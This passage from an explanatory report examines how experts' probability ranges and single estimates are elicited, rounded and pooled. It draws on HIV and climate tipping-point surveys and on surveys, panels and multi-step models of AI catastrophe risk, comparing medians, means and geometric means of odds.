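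An answer of 50%, on the other hand, did not reliably show that someone had no idea. Of the people who first said 50%, 48% turned out to have an imprecise probability, compared with 54% of those whose first answer was neither 0% nor 50%. The interviewers in Malawi asked anyone who said 50 whether they meant it or were just unsure, and asked those who were unsure for a best guess.

### Wider ranges and changes of mind

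A range is of little use if its width reflects only a habit of speech. The survey in Malawi included a randomized experiment to test this. After the first interview, half the participants learned that about 10% of people in such relationships catch HIV in a year; the average participant had estimated 90%. By a second interview one to four months later, the information had lowered estimates by about 35 percentage points on average.

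People with wider ranges changed their estimates more, by a further 2.5 points for each additional 10 points of width. The result held when Kerwin and Pandey adjusted for people's starting estimates, age, education and other characteristics. They randomized the information but not the width, so some unmeasured trait could still explain both the wider ranges and the larger changes. The effect appeared for the yearly risk, which the information was about, but not for the risk from a single sexual act.

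This result helps to choose between two models of what a range means. In the first, a person has an ordinary probability distribution over the true rate, and a wide range means they have little evidence for their estimate, so new evidence moves it a long way. The second, based on Walley's theory of imprecise probability, updates the two ends of the range separately. Suppose someone's prior belief counts for as much as ten observations, and they learn that one of ten new cases led to infection. A range of 80–100% becomes 45–55%, while an exact 90% becomes 50%. The midpoint moves 40 points in both cases, so in this model the width of the range does not affect how far the estimate moves.

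The data fit the first model better on this point. But both models predict that evidence makes people's ranges narrower, and the information made them wider among people with the highest starting estimates. Learning that they had been badly wrong apparently also made these people less sure of their new estimates.

### Rounded numbers as hidden ranges

Most surveys have no follow-up questions, but analysts can sometimes estimate how much people round. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed inferring how a person rounds from their answers to all the probability questions in a survey, then replacing each answer with the interval of beliefs that would round to it.

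A person who answers dozens of questions using only 0%, 50% and 100% seems to be rounding to the nearest of the three, so their "50%" could mean anything from 25% to 75%, and their "0%" anything up to 25%. If another person uses every multiple of 10, their "10%" means 5–15%. A third person, who sometimes says 3% or 47%, appears to round to whole percentages, so their "10%" means 9.5–10.5%.

*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) refined the method using seven waves of the Health and Retirement Study, each with 22 to 38 such questions. About half the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. The refined method therefore estimates rounding separately for answers from 25% to 75% and for answers outside that band. It also treats questions on health, personal finances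 and the economy separately, because people round differently in each.

Rounding can affect the geometric mean of odds more than the arithmetic mean. Suppose five panelists who always round to the nearest 10% answer 0%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 18%, but if we replace each answer with the interval it could have been rounded from, the mean could be anywhere from 14% to 23%. The geometric mean of odds could be anywhere from 0% to 19%, because the panelist who answered 0% may believe exactly 0% or almost 5%. An analyst who averages log-odds therefore needs the lowest answers to be more precise than whole percentages.

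The method doesn't work for an expert who answers only one question about AI catastrophe, since one answer shows no pattern. It also assumes that people round a definite belief. In the dementia survey, most people who said they had rounded then gave a range, which suggests that many people who round have no definite belief. Manski and Molinari themselves recommended adding questions about how much people round and why.

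### How often ranges contain the truth

An analyst can check a range for a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, against the outcome. We call the share of ranges that contain the true value their coverage. To compare or combine ranges, the analyst first has to know how confident each person was in theirs. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of estimates in natural resource management, asked participants for a best estimate, two bounds and their confidence that the bounds contained the truth. The researchers then stretched or shrank every range to 80% confidence. If someone's best estimate is 20 and they are 50% confident in a range of 10–40, multiplying the distance from 20 to each bound by 80/50, or 1.6, gives a range of 4–52.

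The same stretching can produce negative values when probabilities are small. A best guess of 5% with a range of 1–10% at 50% confidence would become −1.4% to 13%. An analyst would have to cut the range off at zero or stretch it in log-odds.

The way analysts merge ranges has a large effect on coverage. Suppose five experts each give a range for a quantity. The ranges are equally wide, and each contains the truth only half the time. The experts' errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The three merging methods from the earlier section on imprecise probability then give the following results.

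| Method | Chance that the merged range contains the truth | Average width, compared with one expert's range |
|---|---|---|
| Average the lower ends and the upper ends | 87% | The same |
| Hull, from the lowest end to the highest | 99.8% | 2.7 times as wide |
| Intersection, only the values in every range | 3% | Narrower, and often empty |

Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges works well here because their errors partly cancel while the width stays the same. But experts who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, averaging the ends raises coverage only from 50% to 62%. The right amount of widening therefore depends on how correlated the experts' errors are, which analysts can learn only from questions with known answers.

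Probability ranges are harder to check, because a single event either happens or doesn't, and both results are compatible with a range like 1–10%. Researchers can check whether such ranges contain the true probability only where they know the underlying rate, as in the HIV survey, where it was 10%. No more than 5% of respondents gave an estimate below 40%, and anyone at 40% or above needed a range at least 30 points wide to include 10%. No more than 10% gave a range that wide, so at least 85% of the ranges missed the true rate. Long familiarity with HIV had led people to give narrow ranges without making them accurate, so a narrow range for AI catastrophe isn't good evidence that its author knows more.

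### Probability ranges for climate tipping points

The closest precedent for a survey of ranges about AI catastrophe comes from climate science. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked scientists about five large changes: a near-shutdown of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the breakup of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the loss of at least half the Amazon rainforest, and a shift toward lasting El Niño conditions. As with AI, there was little data, and scientists couldn't settle the question with models.

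The survey ran from October 2005 to April 2006. It asked experts for the probability that each of three levels of warming by 2200, measured from 2000, would trigger the change. Triggering a change meant starting it or making it inevitable, because an ice sheet can take many centuries to melt. Of the 52 scientists who took part, 43 gave probabilities and nine declined.

The questionnaire had experts rule out probabilities. They first said whether triggering or not triggering was more likely, then crossed out verbal descriptions of likelihood that didn't fit their beliefs, and finally gave a cautious lower and upper probability. The program checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

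The ranges were wide, with a third of them spanning at least 50 percentage points, but they were still informative. For warming above 4 °C, most experts put the lower end at 10% or more for each of the five changes, and at 50% or more for Greenland and the Amazon.

#### Combining the experts

For each change, Kriegler and colleagues used the ranges from the scientists who rated their own expertise on it most highly. They averaged the lower ends and the upper ends separately, having found that outliers affected this rule less than the others they tried, including logarithmic pooling. Because they doubted that every expert deserved the same weight, they did a second calculation in which each expert's weight could vary between zero and twice the equal share. They chose the weights that made the lower end as low and the upper end as high as possible. With an even number of experts, the new lower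 end is the average of the lowest half of the lower ends.

The three AI experts from earlier sections answered 1–10%, 5–20% and 10–90%. Averaging their ranges with equal weights gave 5.3–40%. If each weight can vary from zero to two thirds, the lower end can fall to 2.3% (two thirds of 1% plus one third of 5%), and the upper end can rise to 67%.

#### At least one of five

The next step was to calculate the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes, which depends on how the changes affect each other. Suppose two changes have probabilities of 20% and 30%. If they are independent, the probability of at least one is 44%. If the first doubles the probability of the second, both happen 12% of the time, and the probability of at least one falls to 38%. If the first never happens without the second, it is 30%. So if the individual probabilities stay fixed, the chance of at least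 one is lower when the changes make each other more likely.

The researchers asked experts how much one change would raise or lower the probability of another. Most respondents saw some effect in 12 of the 20 pairings, and in seven of these they mostly expected the first change to make the second more likely. The calculation used a range for the size of each effect, and every range included no effect. It gave the following bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the changes.

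| Warming above the level in 2000 | Equal weights | Weights from zero to double |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 10–86% | 0% to about 100% |
| 2–4 °C | 36% to about 100% | 16% to about 100% |
| Above 4 °C | 69% to about 100% | 56% to about 100% |

The upper bounds contain almost no information. Even if each of five independent changes had an upper probability of only 50%, the upper bound for at least one happening would be 97%. Kriegler and colleagues therefore drew their conclusions from the lower bounds, and reported the more cautious ones, 16% and 56%, in their abstract. As a check, they combined individual experts' answers in many different ways, and the cautious ranges contained at least 96% of the results.

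The researchers didn't reduce the ranges to single numbers, so they couldn't calculate one expected loss. But they kept a distinction that midpoints would have hidden. The midpoints of the cautious ranges are 50%, 58% and 78%. The 50% comes from a range of 0% to 100%, which rules nothing out, yet it looks almost as alarming as the 58%, which comes from a range with a lower bound of 16%.

A lower bound is enough for some decisions. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a precaution is worth buying if the probability is above 5%. For warming above 2 °C, even the cautious lower bounds exceed 5%, so the precaution is worth buying wherever in the range the right probability lies. For lower warming, the decision depends on the weights, because the lower bound is 10% with equal weights and 0% without them. The decision also depends on the weights for the three AI experts, whose lower bound falls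 from 5.3% to 2.3% when the weights can vary. A lower bound helps only if even the less worried experts rule out very small probabilities, and many AI experts do not.

The study had weaknesses that a survey on AI would share. The scientists volunteered, so those worried about tipping points may have been more likely to take part. Asking about a specific disaster may also make it seem more probable. Kriegler and colleagues argue that ranges reduce this last problem, because an expert can express concern with a high upper end and doubt with a lower end of zero. Experts gave a lower end of zero in 71% of cases for the smallest warming, 33% for medium warming and 10% for the largest.

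*Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, a later study, gives a single number for the risk that at least one of four tipping elements tips. That number is the share of model runs in which this happens. For each of nine temperature paths per emissions scenario, the model was run with 11,000 combinations of values drawn from ranges for the tipping thresholds, timescales and interactions. A single number is easier to use, but it depends on how often the sampling picks each part of the ranges. The experts' ranges alone don't determine that, because a range doesn't imply that every value in it is equally likely.

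### When people must give one number

When someone's belief is spread over several probabilities, proper scoring rules reward them for reporting the mean, as the previous section showed. In a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the median may be closer to what we intuitively call the person's true belief. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 2.2%, and nine tenths of the mean comes from the highest value.

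In their main text, they go further and claim that the rational choice is the higher end of the range, because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily. This is only roughly true. In the example, the best report is 2.2%, well above the median of 0.1%, and its expected logarithmic penalty is 0.107. The expected penalty is 0.154 for reporting either the median or the top value of 10%.

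The mean is also the right number for an expected-loss calculation, so the incentive to report it is not necessarily a distortion. The problem arises when readers take the 2.2% as the figure the forecaster finds most plausible.

It is also unclear whether people report the mean. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which people's estimates of the mean of lopsided samples were biased toward the median, while their estimates of the median were fairly accurate. A forecaster with the spread above might therefore aim for 2.2% and report something much lower. Most survey respondents aren't scored anyway, and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded participants on its long-term questions for predicting each other's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the published medians could now pull later forecasts toward them.

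#### Percentages or odds

Whether people answer in odds or percentages can matter much more than the choice between mean and median. The tournament's organizers also surveyed the public about human extinction. When the survey asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, people's estimates were six orders of magnitude lower, according to a passage in the full report that a reader highlighted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A drop of that size would take an estimate from 1% to 1 in 100 million. The choice of averaging formula changed the result for the earlier panel of five about fourfold.

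The reader suggested that the cause was anchoring, meaning that people stay close to whatever numbers the question brings to mind. Percentages suggest numbers from 1 to 99, while people usually see odds used for lotteries and other very unlikely events. Another commenter suspected that the examples given with the question mattered more than the use of odds, and proposed a new test pairing percentages with very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and odds with common ones, such as a coin toss. Without such a test, we can't tell which of the two answers is closer to what people believe, or whether they had any stable belief to report.

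An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader replied that even a much smaller effect would matter, since a thousandfold shift would turn an expert's 2% into 1 in 50,000. A survey that randomly assigned experts to the two formats could cheaply measure the effect among them.

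### How people act on ranges

Delavande and colleagues looked at whether people's ranges for COVID-19 predicted how carefully they behaved. In their model, people act on a single probability, which is the lower end of their range plus α times its width, where α is a number from 0 to 1. An α of 0.5 gives the midpoint, and an α of 1 gives the upper end, the worst case. The average graduate's range for catching COVID-19 was about 14–37%, which gives 25.5% for an α of 0.5 and 32.4% for an α of 0.8.

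The survey asked people for ranges under careful and careless behavior, to separate what they thought precautions would achieve from the risks they were already taking. People took more precautions if they expected them to lower the minimum probability, an effect of 0.16 standard deviations of the behavior index. They also took more if they expected precautions to narrow the range, even when the expected change in the minimum was the same, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. The results also suggest that people gave more weight to the worst case than to the best. Someone who weighs the two this way and reads that the risk of AI catastrophe is 1–10% will act as if it were higher than the midpoint of 5.5%.

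Ignoring ranges can lead to wrong predictions about what people will do. Giustinelli and colleagues show this with a model of who buys insurance for long-term care. Suppose a policy is worth buying if the risk of dementia is above 30%, and someone says their risk is 20% but has a range of 10–50%. An analyst who knows only the 20% figure would predict that they won't buy the policy, but they will if they give enough weight to the upper end of their range.

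A span of probabilities can also come from disagreement. Two experts may both answer 10–30%, or one may say exactly 10% and the other exactly 30%. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs*, treat these as separate cases in their experiments on how people combine beliefs. The formula with α gives the same result for both cases if we apply it to the whole span, and the arithmetic mean of the midpoints is 20% in both. But in the first case the experts agree that the evidence doesn't support an exact figure, while in the second each gives an exact figure that the other rejects. More evidence might narrow the shared range, but when the experts give conflicting exact figures, the first step is to ask them why they disagree.

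## Surveys and panels on AI catastrophe

Most surveys on AI catastrophe ask each person for a single probability, so there are no ranges to reduce. Researchers still have to combine dozens or hundreds of answers into one figure, and they usually publish the median. The arithmetic mean is often several times higher, and the geometric mean of odds can be lower than both.

### Surveys from 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Participants answered separately for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and for one in which it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The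 Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

We can infer little about the other summaries from the medians. For 2100 with rapid progress, the median was 10%. The arithmetic mean could be as low as 5%, if the lower half all said 0% and everyone else said 10%, or as high as 55%, if the lower half all said 10% and everyone else said 100%. The geometric mean of odds could be almost anything, because the medians don't show how close to zero the lowest answers were. We also can't merge the two columns into one overall probability without knowing how likely the experts think each kind of progress is.

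A survey from February 2026 asked 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment is before 2100, from any cause. The median was 25% and the mean 34.1%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5–95%. Calculating the geometric mean of odds requires the individual answers, but these figures limit it to between about 19% and 50%. If the answers are spread evenly within each quarter of the group, it is about 31%. In that case, the median, mean and geometric mean of odds are fairly close, because nobody answered below 5%.

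### Means and medians in earlier surveys

The gap is much wider among AI researchers in general. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked them for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The answers in the lower half were all 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points, and the upper half contributed the rest.

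The geometric mean of odds is undefined for this survey because some people answered 0% and others 100%. An analyst could replace the zeros with a small number, but the result would depend on the number chosen. If 5% of respondents answered 0%, which is about the smallest share that fits the published spread, replacing their answers with one in a million instead of 0.1% would lower the pooled odds by 29%. If 10% did, the same change would halve the odds.

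By January 2026, AI Impacts had published a reanalysis of the 2023 data and an explanation of its methods, but no results from a newer survey.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Individual forecasts varied much more. Of the 163 participants who answered, seven said exactly 0%, and the other answers ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Without the zeros, the overall median is 1.0%, the geometric mean of odds is about 0.4%, and the arithmetic mean is several times the median, but no more than 9%.

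Kauk also put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The answers are so close together that the choice of summary statistic hardly matters, but this agreement isn't strong evidence that 10% is right. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written and may give a false impression of consensus.

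### A panel with published individual forecasts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues published all 22 final forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, so we can calculate every summary from them.

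| Group | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 23.4% | 20% | 19.5% |
| Skeptics | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| All 22 | 11.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

The report emphasizes the two groups' medians but also gives their means. Its mean for the concerned group, 23.8%, is slightly higher than the average of the published forecasts.

The summaries are close for the concerned group, but for the whole panel the arithmetic mean is ten times the geometric mean of odds. Much of the difference comes from the lowest forecasts. Two skeptics gave a probability of one in a million, and one of them had been unsure how many zeros to use and chose "with frankly very little in the way of logic". If both had said 0.01% instead, the skeptics' geometric mean of odds would have more than doubled, to 0.14%, while their arithmetic mean would have stayed at about 0.46% or 0.47%.

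Whether the panel appears to have become more worried during the project depends on how its forecasts are summarized. The arithmetic mean of all 22 forecasts fell from 14.4% to 11.9%, and the median fell from 3.5% to 2.2%, but the geometric mean of odds rose from 0.85% to 1.2%. The rise was mostly due to a skeptic correcting a typing error, which the report's table lists as a change from one in a billion to one in a million. Without the error, the geometric mean of odds would have been about 1.2% both times.

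Rosenberg and colleagues do use the geometric mean of odds in another part of their analysis, to average two people's probabilities for a near-term event. They chose it partly because it treats an event and its opposite consistently. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) uses geometric averages for its main estimates and also publishes the individual forecasts, so readers can calculate other summaries. For accidental biological or chemical disasters, the forecasts were 10%, 2% and 0.8%, and the published estimate is 2.6%. The group calls this a geometric mean of probabilities, but it is the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of probabilities would be 2.5%, and the arithmetic mean is 4.3%.

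### Who answers

Who is surveyed can affect the estimate more than which summary statistic is used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard University an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% bracket and the mean was 50.5%. The median was about ten times the AI researchers' median, and the mean was about three times their mean. The paper attributes the difference partly to the audience's self-selection, but the question wording and answer format also differed, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

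People who attend a summit on existential security have also chosen to work on the problem, and many presumably did so because they thought the risk was high. Selection can also affect surveys that recruit more widely. In the 2022 tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

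The organizers of the adversarial collaboration selected participants for their views, recruiting skeptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and concerned people whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The summaries for all 22 participants therefore depend on the decision to make the two groups equal in size. If we give the skeptics three times as much total weight as the concerned group, the arithmetic mean falls from 11.9% to 6.2%, the median from 2.2% to 0.5%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.2% to 0.27%. To choose the right weights for any of these averages, we would need to know how common each view is among the relevant experts, or how reliable each group is.

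### What counts as a catastrophe

The groups in the adversarial collaboration came much closer to agreement when the question covered a wider range of harms and a longer period.

| Outcome caused by AI | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Death of more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm within the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

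Here an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. Severe harm also included the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics thought it was spread more evenly over the thousand years.

An AI takeover that left people alive and the economy working would count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey, but not as an existential catastrophe in the adversarial collaboration. Because of the collaboration's definition, a member of the concerned group lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive. Someone who saw only the two numbers might think this person had become less worried about AI taking over.

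Other surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. In that study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm that is hard to measure. LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the LEAP medians for 2030 were only 0.08% and 1%.

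As with the climate tipping points, the overall probability depends on how the risks are related. If each of the 18 had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10% if they all happened together or not at all, and 85% if they were independent.

### Why panels use medians, and what medians leave out

A median limits the influence of a few extreme answers, but the medians for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes often don't add up to 100%. The adversarial collaboration asked people to divide their probability among 11 possible futures, including "other". The concerned group's medians add up to about 92% and the skeptics' to 78%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports arithmetic means for questions of this kind and medians for most others.

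LEAP continued this practice in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts gave, on average, a 35% probability that by 2040 AI will be as important as a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and an 11% probability that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Comparing these averages with LEAP's median probabilities of catastrophe could mislead. If the catastrophe forecasts are as skewed as those in the AI Impacts survey, their mean would be about three times their median.

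People's preference for round numbers also affects medians. If many experts answer exactly 5%, the median can stay at 5% even when others change their minds. In both 2022 and 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

Rounding can also make a median look more certain than it is. In the 2022 tournament, the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from any cause had an upper end only about twice the lower end. Such an interval estimates how much the median might vary between samples of superforecasters. As commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement explained, it doesn't include each person's own uncertainty, and it can be narrow because many people chose the same round number.

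Murphy and colleagues tried to measure individual uncertainty and disagreement in LEAP's first three waves, which had a panel of 339 experts. For quantities such as AI's share of electricity use, they asked experts for a best guess and for figures they thought had a 25% and a 75% chance of being too high. When these answers were combined into one distribution, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation across questions, and disagreement between experts made up 51%.

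A chart of only the experts' best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the variance. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the full distribution would be about 1.4 times as wide as the chart showed. A single median of the best guesses leaves out the uncertainty and the disagreement. For instance, the median LEAP expert predicted that Americans would report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly. But experts saw a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion, which may matter more to someone planning for a bad year.

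The 49% figure doesn't directly apply to AI catastrophe. An expert who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe is expressing uncertainty about whether it will happen, but LEAP's catastrophe figures don't show whether that expert would be equally comfortable with 5% or 20%. The studies in the previous section suggest that many people would give a range if they could.

### A predicted vote reported as a probability

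LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. LEAP's first report misstated this as a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the mistake.

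Two experts can both answer 23% while giving rapid progress very different chances of being the panel's most popular choice. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress and that most of the others will choose moderate progress, which leaves rapid progress no chance of being the most popular choice. The other might think there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose rapid progress and a 77% chance that nobody will, which gives it a 23% chance of being the most popular.

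An analyst who mistook 23% for the probability of rapid progress could then misestimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the analyst used LEAP's later medians for 2100, 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, and ignored everything in between. A 23% chance of rapid progress would give an overall risk of 3.8%. If the experts actually thought the chance was 5%, the overall risk would be 2.4%, and if they thought it was 50%, the risk would be 6%.

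A later LEAP question avoided this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%, which we can read as a probability, although it is still a forecast of what the panel will say.

### Ranges from public figures

Public figures often give ranges in interviews and posts. These ranges are weaker evidence than surveys because the speakers aren't a sample of any defined group and usually answer different questions, but they still help show how much the conversion rules matter. The table uses ranges attributed to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic; the computer scientist Scott Aaronson; and Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder.

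| Rule | Amodei, 10–25% | Aaronson, 5–50% | Mann, 0–10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Midpoint | 17.5% | 27.5% | 5% |
| Mean of a uniform spread over log-odds | 16.6% | 21.8% | Undefined |
| Mean of a uniform spread over log-probability | 16.4% | 19.5% | Undefined |
| Geometric mean of odds of the two ends | 16.1% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities of the two ends | 15.8% | 15.8% | 0% |

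All the rules except maximum entropy give similar numbers for Amodei's range, because its upper end is only two and a half times its lower end. The results differ more for Aaronson's range. Mann's range runs from 0% to 10%, and both geometric means give 0% because the lower end is zero.

The ranges can also be hard to interpret. Lists of P(doom) figures give 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The range comes from a 2022 piece about a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon. Karnofsky expressed little sympathy there for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. This is an opinion about which estimates are reasonable, so taking the midpoint would attribute to Karnofsky a 50% credence that the piece didn't state. Some listed figures are also very old. The 5–50% range for Shane Legg, a co-founder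 of Google DeepMind, comes from a 2011 interview.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said that his own impression is that the risk is above 50%, but he lowers this to 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Averaging the lower figure with those same people's estimates would count their opinions twice. This can happen in panels too. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration doubled their forecast because most of the other participants had given higher ones. A survey could reduce the problem by asking for both kinds of estimate and pooling those that people reached on their own.

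## Risk models that multiply several uncertain steps

Surveys usually ask for the probability of catastrophe as a whole. Some researchers instead divide the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. This makes it easier to see where experts disagree, but it also gives analysts more ways to combine the same answers, which can produce different totals.

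Modest ranges widen quickly when multiplied. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 50–80% for each of six steps. The upper end of each range is 1.6 times the lower end, but the product of the six lower ends is 1.6% and the product of the upper ends is 26%, about 17 times as much. Taking the midpoint of each range and then multiplying gives 7.5%, while multiplying the ends first and then taking the midpoint gives 13.9%.

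### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which argues for six premises about what will happen by 2070. It gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% |
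| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

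Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to about 5%. In May 2022, he raised the total to more than 10% without giving new probabilities for the premises.

Carlsmith also entered low-end and high-end estimates for every premise, and the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. It would reach either extreme only if all the estimates were wrong in the same direction. Drawing a random value for each premise narrowed the range, but Carlsmith warned that this method missed some of the correlations between premises.

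A long chain can also bias the total downward. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they give later premises probabilities that are too low. They may also avoid answers near 100%, in which case every extra premise lowers the total. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product is only a lower bound. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. To check whether the number of premises mattered, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because someone who already has a total in mind can easily choose numbers that match it.

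Other people's answers to the same questions were less consistent. In 2023, superforecasters reviewed the argument, and their median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%. Their median for all six being true was 1%, five times as high. One of Carlsmith's earlier reviewers gave probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. The biases above may explain part of such gaps. For a group, the arithmetic may explain another part, because the product of the group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products.

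The same biases could raise the estimate if the model multiplied the steps needed for survival. Suppose humanity survives only if six things all go right, and a cautious respondent gives each a 60% chance. The chance of survival is then 4.7%, and the risk is 95%. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher and another of the reviewers, argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, but we can't tell whether he is correct by averaging the answers in a different way.

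### Froolow's simulation

In 2022, a health economics modeler with the forum name Froolow published *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which applied random sampling to a version of Carlsmith's model. Froolow wrote it for a competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed. The fund said a figure such as 3% would greatly change its plans.

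Froolow surveyed 42 people from the blog Astral Codex Ten and two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey left out Carlsmith's first premise because its questions were conditional on AGI having arrived. It added a step in which nobody deliberately orders the AGI to wipe out humanity, because the competition covered only AI that was out of control.

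Froolow simulated 5,000 totals, each by drawing a random respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilizations. Froolow also changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% so that all the odds would be finite. As a result, an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than one of 100%.

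The simulated totals cluster at low values because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the total to 0.8%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%. With six random draws, there is a good chance that at least one will be low.

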